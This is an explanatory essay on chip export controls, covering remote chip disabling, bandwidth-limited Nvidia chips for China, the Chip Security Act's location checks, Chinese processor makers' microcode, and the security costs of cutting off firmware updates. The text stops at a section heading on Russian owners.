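In 2014 the Scottish company FTDI, whose sale British ministers later forced, used a driver to disable chips it had not made. FTDI's own chips connect a computer's USB port to instruments, circuit boards and other equipment that use an older type of connection. Counterfeiters sold imitations that worked with FTDI's driver.

Every USB device gives the computer a product number, which the operating system uses to choose a driver. In autumn 2014 FTDI released a Windows driver that set this number to zero in the memory of counterfeit FTDI chips, so Windows could no longer identify the devices containing them. Many people received the driver automatically through Windows Update.

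Because the driver had changed the chip's memory, the device still failed with an older driver or on another computer. Owners could restore the number with the right software, but first they had to find out what had happened. Many had bought equipment in good faith from a company that may not have known the chips were fake. After an outcry, FTDI withdrew the driver in October and promised a gentler approach. A later version left the memory alone and made counterfeits send a message that the device was not genuine.

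FTDI had a legitimate grievance, and its driver did identify counterfeits. But the update harmed whoever owned the equipment at the time, after the counterfeiters had already been paid. Remotely disabling a smuggled AI chip would raise the same problem if the smuggler had sold it to a buyer who didn't know its history.

### Slower connections for China

Nvidia's mining limit had to detect a particular kind of calculation, and miners could change how they ran that calculation. Restricting how fast chips exchange data avoids this problem because the limit applies whatever the data are for. It also slows AI training in particular, since companies spread that work across thousands of chips that constantly share results.

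The American export rule of October 2022 covered powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 reached that speed. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version limited to 400. It later offered them the H800, a similarly slowed version of the H100, which reached 900.

A limit in ordinary firmware would have been risky for Nvidia, because the rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher speed. Nvidia told Reuters in November 2022 that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", but did not describe how the limit worked. The statement fits a hardware change, most likely blown fuses, much better than a driver setting.

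The limit seems to have held, since nobody is known to have restored the full speed, but its effect was smaller than American officials had hoped. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data. This reduced the computing power available for other work but made good use of the slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed from the test and judged chips by their processing power, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls.

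### What the Chip Security Act would require

Export rules of this kind limit which chips can be shipped to China, but they do less to stop chips that are shipped to a country such as Malaysia and then sent on to China. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, describes shell companies that import chips legally into a third country, relabel them, send them to China and then disappear. BIS has few people to look for these companies.

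Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to deal with this, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster backed a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Huizenga's office.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the Act for the annual defence bill, defines a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". The examples include regular inspections at the buyer's declared site, regular statements from a trusted company, normally an American one, that it still has all its chips under secure control, and sending the chip a message and timing the reply. A company could therefore comply without changing any code, if the Commerce Department allowed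 it to.

Under this June 2026 text, the department would have 210 days to report to Congress on which methods are feasible and cost-effective. Within a year of enactment, it would have to require a mechanism on covered chips that go abroad. The 2025 version allowed only 180 days (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could also record where each exported chip is and who uses it, and require companies to report failed checks and signs of tampering. Chips inside the United States and chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres would be exempt.

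The amendment also does not direct the department to require a mechanism that may hinder the chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch disables a chip from a distance, and geofencing stops it from working outside a permitted area. The amendment does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware either. Any compulsory location check would therefore presumably have to run in firmware or other software, using keys already in the chips.

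On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Five days later, a senior House Republican released the text of more than 4,000 pages, and the House could vote that same week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Shepardson and Freifeld confirm that the text contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, though details may have changed since June.

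The other two bills would restrict sales. The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would press American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. All three bills have a good chance because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. But in 2025 lobbying by Nvidia, with White House support, helped remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's bill, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026).

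### Working out a distance from a delay

GPS is a poor way to track AI chips, because people can fake its signals, which often cannot get through the walls of a data centre anyway, as AI Frontiers explains in *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The leading alternative relies on the fact that no message travels faster than light. It works like this:

1. A landmark server, a computer in a known and trusted place, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
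2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker put inside it, and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the timer and uses the matching public key to check that this particular chip made the signature.
4. The server multiplies the delay by the speed of light and halves the result, because the message had to go there and back.

Because the number is random, no one can prepare the reply in advance, and the signature prevents another computer, closer to the server, from answering in the chip's place.

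Suppose a chip's owner declares that it is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in neighbouring Singapore receives the chip's reply 6 milliseconds after sending it a signal. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the signal and reply could have covered at most 1,800 kilometres, or 900 each way. The chip therefore cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. Signals in optical fibre travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light, which would put the chip within 600 kilometres, but a cautious inspector would use the 900-kilometre limit in case a smuggler had a faster connection.

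If the reply took 20 milliseconds, the limit on the chip's distance would be 3,000 kilometres, which includes Hainan and much of southern China. But the chip might still be in Johor on a slow network. Cable detours, network queues and the time the chip needs to sign all delay the reply, and each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the limit. A fast reply can therefore rule out China, but a slow one doesn't prove that the chip is there.

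A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than light allows. For this reason, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from an American think tank, describes the method as harder to deceive than GPS, though less precise. The method depends on the secret key staying in the chip. If someone extracted the key, a computer in Johor could reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Shen and Qin have extracted a comparable secret from one of AMD's server processors.

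A smuggler's simplest response is to stop the chip from replying. A data centre can train AI models without letting its chips answer a server in Singapore. The inspector would learn only that the chip had stopped replying, possibly because of a network fault, and someone would have to visit in person to find out why.

### Trials and costs

Transformer reports that the method has been shown to work on Nvidia's H100, an important chip, with ordinary rented Google servers as landmarks. Modern Nvidia chips can prove their identity with a built-in key, because customers need this for confidential computing. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, says Nvidia's documents show that the key is in place.

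In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers can install to monitor their chips across several data centres. The tool could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia would not discuss whether the tool could prevent smuggling. It probably couldn't do much, since it is optional and smugglers have no reason to install it.

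The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's staff told him otherwise in technical discussions, reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment on his account. But Fleet Intelligence and the H100 demonstration make his account easy to believe, at least for a basic version of the tracking.

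IAPS estimated that setting up a system in software and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Another IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, is for 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Renting servers might be cheaper. Even the highest figure is small compared with the $1 billion of Nvidia chips that secretly reached China in three months of 2025, according to a Financial Times investigation.

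The limits on what the replies can prove are a bigger problem than cost. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from Georgetown University, compared several methods and favoured timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET expects such a system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but finds "significant shortcomings" that it thinks people have not taken seriously enough. It recommends that BIS first let companies try different methods, and that a certified third party run the servers so that chip makers would not be checking their own sales.

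Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the Act calls for "periodic" inspections, which would give a dishonest owner time to move things around beforehand. She wants them to be random or at very short notice. That seems right, especially if an inspector comes because particular chips have stopped replying.

### Would tracking lead to more sales?

Supporters argue that the United States could export more freely if it knew where its chips ended up. The *Chip Security Act* (2025), in the version published by Bill Huizenga's office, predicted "streamlined and larger shipments" to more international partners. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the Act essential to spreading American AI technology abroad without helping adversaries.

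This is plausible for a country such as Malaysia, where American officials worry less about the declared buyer than about where the chips will go next. A government that can check where the chips are has less reason to refuse a licence. But under the June text, the Commerce Department would only tell Congress whether chips with security mechanisms should face looser controls, and it could decide that they should not. Chip makers would have to accept the checks before knowing whether they would lead to more sales.

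A different objection, published in Tech Policy Press, is that a chip's location means little unless you know who is using it. A chip in Singapore might run services for an American company or train models for an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks would measure the same delay in both cases, so they would do nothing about the second customer. The remote-access rule of November 2026 tries to address this, but it depends on data centres knowing who their customers are and being honest about them.

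### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia has directed most of its criticism at a built-in way to disable chips, which the Act does not require. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, the company's chief security officer argues that such a mechanism would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia's chips run in hospital scanners and air-traffic systems, so anyone who gained control of the disabling mechanism could do enormous damage.

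Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes the Act, cite the Clipper chip. The US government introduced this encryption chip in 1993 and kept a way to read what people encrypted with it. A researcher at AT&T found a serious design flaw the next year, and only one commercial phone used the chip.

The Clipper chip is a good argument against kill switches. The industry's record with keys, from PKfail to the theft at MSI, suggests that somebody would eventually lose control of a master key for disabling AI chips. Clipper is a much less convincing argument against timed replies, which reveal roughly how far away a chip is but do not let anyone read its data or stop its work. New firmware can contain new flaws, but a short program that signs a number gives attackers few new opportunities, particularly on chips that already sign numbers for other purposes.

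*The Chip Security Act*, published by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. This overstates the amendment, which says only that it does not direct the Commerce Department to require them. The amendment gives foreign buyers no firm promise that their chips will be free of kill switches, because it doesn't stop chip makers from adding them voluntarily and leaves the department's other powers under export law unchanged.

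Nvidia's position also has a weakness. The company accepts software features that the user controls, but it imposed a mining limit that users did not want and could not officially turn off. Nvidia also signs the firmware that its recent chips need to start. Even without a kill switch, it could add a new limit to its next release, bundled with bug fixes. Customers could refuse the release, and smugglers surely would, so updates are a poor way to restrict chips that prohibited users already have.

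In 2024 the Washington think tank CNAS discussed a scheme in which a chip would need a new signed licence from time to time and would lose performance without one. A smuggled chip would slow down even if it never responded to a message. A lawful customer's chip would also slow down if a future American government refused to renew its licence. Customers abroad would have good reason to consider that risk before buying.

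### China's questions about the H20

China raised the issue before the United States had imposed any tracking. Nvidia had designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, for the Chinese market. Washington blocked its sale in April 2025 and relented in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, PC Gamer reported. The summons mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. The regulator cited unnamed American experts who it said considered Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature.

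Nvidia denied that the H20 had any backdoor and published its article on kill switches a few days later, in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The Chinese regulator never published evidence of a backdoor. The denial did little to help sales. In August, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia told suppliers to stop working on it. In September, the regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering another chip Nvidia had designed for China, according to the Financial Times.

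Opponents of the Act can reasonably say that Nvidia lost customers just because the Act was proposed. It is hard to judge how many, because China was already trying to replace foreign processors with its own, and a security scare helped that policy whether or not officials believed it. The reaction of buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf would be a fairer test of whether tracking destroys trust, because they have no such policy to support and no Chinese chip is yet as good as Nvidia's best.

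## Does withholding this code slow a rival chip industry?

Location checks and speed limits apply to finished chips, but governments also restrict low-level code to stop rivals from learning to design their own. The best test of whether this works is Hygon, a Chinese company that built its first processors on technology licensed from AMD and lost AMD's help in 2019. Hygon has kept producing new x86 processors since then. Losing that help may still have slowed it down, but the effect is hard to measure because the American restrictions covered code, technical help and equipment together.

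### What a designer could learn from the code

Processor makers have licensed microcode to each other for about fifty years. When Intel began putting it in microprocessors in 1976, AMD got a copyright licence to it, according to EncycloReader. In the 1980s the Japanese company NEC wrote its own microcode for chips that ran the same programs as Intel's 8086, and Intel accused it of copying. In 1989 an American court held that copyright can protect microcode but that NEC had not infringed Intel's. NEC's evidence included a version written by an engineer who had not seen Intel's code. That version resembled NEC's in places because the hardware left few other ways to do the same job.

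NEC's success suggests that a capable company can build processors without a rival's microcode, although NEC's chips were far simpler than today's. Microcode is also of little direct use on another design, because it controls the circuits of one particular core. A designer who obtained the microcode for AMD's Zen 5 could not run it on a different core, but could still learn from it how AMD handles a difficult instruction.

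Rivals can probably learn more from some kinds of firmware. Every server processor has to adjust the timing of its signals to the memory chips at start-up, and the code for this reflects years of testing with many manufacturers' parts. A new chip maker can write its own code, but must repeat much of the testing.

### AMD's venture in Chengdu

In February 2016 AMD formed a joint venture with a Chinese company that American documents call Higon or THATIC, now Hygon Information Technology, which is listed in Shanghai. The venture consisted of two companies in Chengdu. AMD owned 51 per cent of HMC, which helped arrange manufacturing, according to Wccftech's *AMD THATIC Hit With U.S. Blacklist, No More Zen Cores For China*. AMD had a minority stake in the other, which designed the chips. The split probably had a legal purpose. AMD's right to make x86 processors depends partly on an agreement with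 Intel that limits whom AMD can share it with, so it was safer for a company AMD controlled to hold the licence.

AMD's accounts for 2019 show that it contributed patents, while its partner paid for the venture's operations. AMD licensed technology to the venture for $293 million, payable as the work reached milestones, plus a royalty on sales. A development agreement followed in March 2017, and AMD recorded $86 million in 2018 when it completed all the agreement's technology milestones. AMD had therefore transferred much of the know-how before the US government intervened.

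Published accounts of the deal do not specify whether that know-how included microcode. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV* (2019) initially reported that the venture had access to the register transfer level of AMD's Zen design, which is roughly the source code for the circuits. AMD then said it had not transferred this, but that the venture could modify some parts of the design for Chinese customers. AMD declined to give more detail about what it had licensed.

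The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2019 that Pentagon officials had wanted AMD to submit the deal to CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment. AMD refused, arguing that the committee had no jurisdiction over joint ventures. The company denied doing anything improper (Pressman, 2019, *AMD Denies Improperly Giving Sensitive Chip Technology to China*). In a statement reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement*, AMD said it had briefed the Defense and Commerce Departments, among others, from 2015 and received no objections, and that the Commerce Department had told it the technology was not restricted.

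Both accounts could be true, since the Commerce Department could have found the transfer lawful while officials elsewhere disliked it. AMD also stressed that the licensed technology was slower than other processors on the market, including its own first EPYC server chip, according to CRN's *AMD Disputes WSJ Story Claiming Chinese Joint Ventures Sidestepped U.S. Regulations*. That is weak reassurance if the worry is about learning, because an engineer can learn how to design a processor from a slow one and build a faster one later.

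### What the 2019 listing stopped

On 24 June 2019 the US government added Higon, both Chengdu companies and two other Chinese organisations to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) required a licence to supply them with anything subject to US export rules, with a presumption that applications would be denied.

The Bureau's reasons for the listing concerned Sugon, a supercomputer maker that it described as Higon's majority owner. Sugon had publicly acknowledged having military customers and was one of three organisations leading China's effort to build the next generation of supercomputers. The Bureau did not mention microcode or firmware in its explanation of the rule.

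The listing ended AMD's technical services to Hygon, which has told investors that it developed its later products and technology itself. Hygon could still use what AMD had already licensed, and AMD recorded royalties of $34 million in 2023 and $48 million in 2024 from products based on the 2016 licence. The venture no longer appears in the note on joint ventures in AMD's accounts for 2025, perhaps because AMD left it or because the sums became too small to report there.

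People also overstate the listing's role in limiting Hygon to one generation of Zen. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had already said at a conference in Taiwan that the company would not license newer technology to Chinese companies. Even without the listing, Hygon would probably have had to design its next cores itself, though it might have been able to consult AMD's engineers.

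### What Hygon has built since

Hygon's first server processor, Dhyana, was so close to AMD's EPYC that Wccftech called it a clone. Its successors differ more from EPYC. In June 2026 Hygon presented the C86-5G, with 128 cores that can each run four threads, or streams of instructions, at once. Mujtaba (2026), in *Hygon's 128-Core & 512-Thread C86 CPU Targets Intel Xeon*, reports that the chip has a new core design, does at least 15 per cent more work per clock cycle than its predecessor and supports AVX-512, a set of instructions for processing many numbers at once. Hygon claims it will rival Intel's Xeon 6.

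The original Zen could run only two threads per core and did not support AVX-512. If the C86-5G works as Hygon describes, Hygon's engineers can now change a core in ways that need new circuits and, very probably, new microcode. Outsiders still need to test Hygon's claims. Mujtaba describes the chip as under development, but Hygon's slide lists it as mass-produced.

Hygon has grown quickly since making its first annual profit, of 327 million yuan, in 2021. Its profit for 2025 was about 2.5 billion yuan ($350 million), based on the annual report, 海光信息's *2025年年度报告* (2026), which lists dividends of 557 million yuan, or 21.88 per cent of profit. Revenue rose 58 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, though growth was slowing and the share price had fallen steeply, according to Li's *Hygon's revenue jumps 58% on AI chip demand* (2026). Hygon also makes AI processors, which the Chinese cloud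 company UCloud began renting out in August, according to TechNode's *UCloud brings Hygon's Tianxi AI accelerators to public cloud* (2026).

### Whose microcode runs on a Hygon chip?

Hygon distributes its own microcode updates, and the best public evidence of this is in changes its engineers have proposed to Linux. Pu's patch, *x86/microcode/hygon*, added support for a Hygon microcode file separate from AMD's and described Hygon's microcode loading as compatible with AMD's. Fu (2026) repeated that description word for word in a patch of the same name, which proposed the change for the main version of Linux in March. By April, a second version of *x86/microcode/hygon* had given Hygon its own 927-line driver.

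After researchers discovered EntrySign, a flaw that let them forge AMD microcode patches, Linux developers tightened how the kernel handles AMD's microcode files. In May 2025 an engineer in Hygon's group reported that the changes had broken microcode loading on Hygon processors (liaoxuan, *Bug 20923*, 2025). The number of each newer AMD patch identifies the chip it is for, but Hygon still relied on an older table that matches patches to chips. As the two companies' products diverge, Hygon has to do more of this maintenance itself.

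Security firmware is a similar case. *Bug 8571* (wojiaohanliyang, 2024) describes two ways to update the firmware behind Hygon's version of confidential computing: the driver can load it automatically, or a user can install it while the machine is running. Support for the newest Hygon processors involves more than microcode. *Add support for Hygon family 18h models 4h-8h* (Fu, 2026) lists changes to how Linux identifies the cores, measures the cache and finds the sound hardware.

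None of this shows who wrote the microcode. A shared file format could result from AMD handing over its microcode source and tools, from AMD supplying only finished files, or from Hygon working out the format from documents and experiments. Neither company is known to have published which of these happened, or whether Hygon has its own signing key. The case therefore shows that a licensee can end up maintaining low-level code, but not how much of AMD's code Hygon needed to do so.

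### Zhaoxin and Loongson

Zhaoxin took a different route to x86, through VIA, a Taiwanese company with a small x86 business. VIA and the Shanghai city government founded Zhaoxin in 2013. In 2020 VIA agreed to sell it some processor and chipset technology, but not the patents, for about $257 million. Such a sale can give the buyer design files and experienced engineers as well as code, which makes it a more complete transfer than a licence.

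Zhaoxin now says it has all the source code for its x86 processors, according to 快科技's *美国卡了40年的x86技术被兆芯打破！手握1461项专利* (2026), a Chinese news report. "Source code" here may mean the circuit design, the microcode or both. The report also says Zhaoxin has nearly 600 engineers, instructions for Chinese encryption standards and a server chip, the KH-50000, with up to 96 cores. Like Hygon, Zhaoxin can repair its own chips. In October 2025 one of its engineers proposed letting Linux update the processors' microcode after the operating system starts, rather than only earlier in start-up (LeoLiu-oc, *Bug 26822*, 2025).

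Loongson has taken the hardest route. It started with MIPS, an American instruction set, and later replaced it with its own, LoongArch. Foreign companies can't withdraw a licence for LoongArch, but they have written little software for it. The table compares what companies on each route have to supply.

| Route | Right to the instruction set | Microcode | Start-up firmware | Existing x86 programs |
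|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon | Through AMD | Its own files, in a format like AMD's | Must support its own chips and security processor | Run as they are |
| Zhaoxin | Through VIA | Its own updates | Must support its own chips | Run as they are |
| Loongson | Its own | Probably little, because the instructions are simple | Had to be adapted to a new architecture | Need recompiling or translation |
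| RISC-V companies | Open to everyone | Usually little or none | Varies by chip | Need recompiling or translation |

Recompiling a program requires its source code and someone willing to test the result. That is fairly easy for Linux and popular open-source databases, but hard for a hospital's old accounting program whose developer has gone out of business. Translation software can convert x86 instructions while the program runs, but it slows the program and may not handle every driver. Loongson's 16-core server chip, launched in June 2026, fits these limits. *China's Loongson launches homegrown 16-core server CPU built on LoongArch architecture* (Uko, 2026) describes it as aimed at cheap file, database and web servers, which mostly run open-source programs.

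Loongson's difficulty suggests that the obstacle for a rival chipmaker is often running the huge body of software other people have already written, rather than obtaining the processor's own low-level code. An export ban on microcode doesn't affect that software, most of which is already in China. The right to build an x86 processor that can run it is worth more than the microcode.

### China's distrust of Intel

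Chinese buyers have their own reasons to replace foreign processors. In October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry body with ties to the government, called for a security review of Intel's products. It pointed to a series of processor flaws and to crashes in two generations of desktop chips, and described the Management Engine, a separate computer in Intel's chipsets, as a backdoor. Intel replied that it had always put product safety and quality first and would stay in touch with the authorities to clarify the issues.

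The association pointed to real faults. Intel had blamed the crashes partly on microcode that requested too high a voltage, and had issued corrected microcode. But these faults are not evidence of sabotage, and the association published no proof that Intel had built a backdoor for anyone. Its accusation resembles the American one against Huawei, as do the Chinese regulator's later questions about Nvidia's H20.

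China was already replacing foreign processors before the accusations. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that guidelines from December 2023 told government offices to phase out Intel and AMD chips. In November 2025, Reuters reported that officials had also told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30 per cent complete.

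These policies create guaranteed customers, so Zhaoxin's chips don't have to be better than Intel's to sell in this protected market. Zhaoxin's KH-50000 passed the second level of a state "secure and reliable" test in September 2026, according to PR Newswire's *兆芯开胜KH-50000服务器CPU成功通过国家安全可靠Ⅱ级测评* (2026). In November, Lenovo released a small desktop computer for this market with a Zhaoxin processor, according to PR Newswire's *搭载兆芯KX-7000的信创首款AI主机来了！* (2026).

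### Can anyone take back RISC-V?

RISC-V is an instruction set that anyone may use without paying. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began it in 2010, and a Swiss association now maintains the specification. In October 2023 four senior members of Congress from both parties urged the Biden administration to act against China's use of it. One of them, Mike Gallagher, wanted to require Americans to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. The Commerce Department told lawmakers in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks, but no general restriction appears to have followed.

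The main objection to a restriction is that nobody can recall a published specification. Chinese companies already have copies, and US export rules exclude published technology. A restriction could still stop American engineers from helping with unpublished designs. But it would also exclude them from the discussions where members decide on new instructions, while Chinese companies could keep working with the other members.

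American companies depend on RISC-V too. Nvidia puts small RISC-V cores in its graphics processors, including the controller that runs the firmware on its recent chips. In 2024, it said it expected to ship about a billion of these cores that year.

A company that uses a free instruction set such as RISC-V still has to design the core, find its mistakes and write the firmware. DIGITIMES's *Xiaomi-backed Nuclei Sys tests public markets with RISC-V expansion still costly* (2026) illustrates the expense with Nuclei, a Chinese designer of RISC-V processors that began the process of listing its shares in September 2026. Nuclei's gross margin was above 80 per cent, because another copy of a design costs almost nothing to sell, but it still spent more on research and development than it received in revenue. Restrictions on RISC-V would do little to limit access to the instruction set, and might help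 Nuclei raise money by making investors wary of foreign alternatives.

### Buying time or speeding up replacement

Supporters of denying access can point to the eight years between Hygon's first Zen-based chips and the new core it presented in 2026, during which AMD released Zen 2, Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5. With continued access, Hygon could have sold versions of those designs, and its engineers would have seen how AMD solved each problem. The delay probably had some value to the United States, especially for military computing.

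China wanted its own processors long before the United States withheld AMD's help, which counts against the opposing claim that denial gives a rival both a reason and a market to build its own. Loongson's work goes back to 2001 and Zhaoxin's to 2013. Supporters of the claim usually cite supercomputers. The United States put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List in February 2015, after the university had used American processors in its machines. In June 2016 a different Chinese supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world ranking with Chinese processors. But designing a processor and building a record-breaking machine around it takes longer than sixteen months, so that project must have been well under way before the ban.

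Withholding the code more plausibly affects who buys Chinese chips. A Chinese bank that can get EPYC processors reliably has little reason to take on the trouble of switching to a domestic one. If it fears losing supplies or updates, it may switch early, and its spending then funds the next Chinese design. Hygon's rising sales fit this account, but a shortage of AI chips or the government's purchasing rules could also explain them.

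Withholding knowledge probably delays a rival's new design by some years, mostly because the rival loses experienced help, and withholding code adds only a little to the delay. Hygon has shown that it can issue microcode, and Zhaoxin and Loongson had other ways to do without the withheld code. The benefit is largest when the rival has not yet learned the design. By the time the US government acted in 2019, AMD had already delivered the work due under its development agreement, so much of the benefit was lost.

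### Separating code from equipment

Nobody has isolated the effect of withholding code, because Hygon and Loongson lost access to American tools and parts as well. In October 2022 the United States also restricted the equipment that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips. A slow Chinese processor in 2026 could be the result of its design, its firmware or its manufacturing.

Work per clock cycle offers a partial way to separate the effects of design and manufacturing. A core's speed is roughly the work it does in each cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. Work per cycle depends mainly on the design, while cycles per second depend much more on the factory. By AMD's own figures, Zen 2, Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 raised work per cycle by about 15, 19, 13 and 16 per cent, so a Zen 5 core does about 79 per cent more per cycle than the original Zen (1.15 × 1.19 × 1.13 × 1.16 ≈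 1.79). If Hygon's earlier cores had made no progress over the original Zen, the 15 per cent gain it claims for the C86-5G would leave that chip at about 64 per cent of Zen 5's work per cycle. Hygon probably made some progress, so the real gap should be smaller, and independent tests could measure it. Some of the gap could still reflect manufacturing, because a better factory leaves room for larger caches, which raise work per cycle.

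Comparing Chinese chips made with the same manufacturing process would help more. Hygon learned from AMD, Zhaoxin from VIA, and Loongson mostly on its own. With the process held constant, differences in the work their chips do per cycle would reflect design knowledge more than equipment. To isolate the effect of the low-level code, researchers would also need to know how long each company took to go from a first working sample to a product on sale, and how many faults it had to repair in microcode or firmware. Intel and AMD publish long lists of known faults, and similar lists from Chinese makers would be more useful than another benchmark.

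China's LineShine supercomputer took first place in the world ranking in June 2026, but that doesn't settle whether withholding this code slows a rival chip industry. Wang (2026), in *China's LineShine supercomputer tops TOP500, but AI lead remains unclear*, reports that it sustained more than two billion billion calculations a second using only ordinary processors, with Chinese chips, connections and software. A government can reach that speed by buying more processors and electricity. If Hygon's next chips match AMD's performance per cycle but remain scarce or run hot, manufacturing is the main constraint. If they are plentiful but slow and need constant repair, the missing design knowledge matters more.

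## What happens to security when updates are cut off?

Malicious changes and repairs both reach a processor as signed files from its maker. A government that blocks these files to keep out malicious changes also blocks repairs, and owners usually can't install repairs of their own. This is the strongest practical objection to broad controls on low-level code.

Governments have mostly let updates continue because cutting them off would weaken security. The United States let companies support existing Huawei equipment for nearly fifteen months after blacklisting the company, and it still lets foreign drones and routers that Americans already own receive updates. It was much stricter with Russia.

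### Spectre and the update that Intel withdrew

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of flaws in nearly all fast processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work has already moved data into the cache, a small, fast memory near the core. An attacker can time memory reads to work out what the data was. In the second variant of Spectre, the attacker trains the prediction circuits so that another program briefly runs instructions of the attacker's choice and exposes a password or key.

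Nobody could replace those circuits in chips already sold. Intel's microcode updates gave operating systems three new controls. One makes the processor discard its earlier guesses, for example when it switches between programs. Another restricts guessing in privileged code, and the third stops two threads on the same core from influencing each other's guesses. The operating system has to use these controls, so a machine needed updates from two suppliers.

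The microcode did not fix the first variant, in which the processor predicts that a program's own safety check will pass and runs the code that follows before the check finishes. Programmers had to find and change the vulnerable code in kernels and browsers.

Intel's first microcode update also made some machines restart without warning. On 22 January, Intel told computer makers and customers to stop installing it, and Microsoft released a Windows update that switched off the defence against the second variant. Intel issued corrected microcode over the following weeks. In April it said that several older processor families would not receive any, partly because their design made a fix impractical.

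An owner who lost access to updates on 22 January would have had to choose between unexpected restarts and no protection. Even an exemption allowing one final security update would not have helped, because that update was the faulty one.

### Damage that microcode could not undo

The crashes in Intel's 13th- and 14th-generation desktop processors, which Chinese critics later cited against the company, were a different kind of problem. In 2024, Intel traced them to a circuit that distributes the clock signal inside each core. High voltage and heat aged this circuit too quickly, shifting the signal's timing until the processor made mistakes.

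Several things had exposed the circuit to too much voltage, including motherboard settings that exceeded Intel's recommendations and microcode that requested more voltage than the processor needed. Intel released a series of corrections, including one in August 2024 that capped the processor's requests at 1.55 volts and one in September that addressed high requests while the machine was idle or lightly loaded. Most owners had to get these corrections in new system firmware from their motherboard's maker. In May 2025 Intel added another correction for machines that run light work for days at a time.

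None of these updates could repair a circuit that had already aged. Intel replaced damaged processors and added two years to the warranty. An owner who was cut off during those months could have been left with a permanently damaged processor, even after regaining access.

The fault was also not a security flaw in the usual sense, so a rule that permits only security updates might have blocked the fix, even though a hospital or factory would have wanted it.

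### Huawei's temporary licence

A few days after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, BIS issued a temporary general licence, which let every supplier do certain things without applying individually.

The licence let suppliers support existing networks under contracts signed by 16 May 2019. It also allowed software updates for phone models that were on the market by that date, and let people tell Huawei about security flaws in its products. It did not cover new models. The Mate 30 phone, which Huawei launched that September, came without Google's apps.

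BIS had set the licence to last 90 days, but extended it five times, until 13 August 2020. It did so in large part because some rural American telephone companies had built their networks with Huawei equipment and could not replace it in three months. They still had not been able to replace it when the licence expired. Congress set aside $1.9 billion for the replacements, but this was not enough, and it authorised about $3 billion more in December 2024.

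Days after the expiry, BIS introduced a narrower permission with no end date. It covers telling Huawei about flaws as part of security research that keeps existing networks reliable. An American chip maker could apparently warn Huawei about a flaw but would still need a licence to send an unpublished patch.

The expiry probably did less harm to phone owners than many feared. Huawei kept issuing updates for older phones. It designed the main processor in many of its phones and wrote much of the firmware itself. Google's published security fixes fell outside the export rules because the core of Android is open source. A smaller manufacturer that depended on American suppliers for its processors and firmware would have found it much harder to keep issuing updates.

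### Updates for Russian owners

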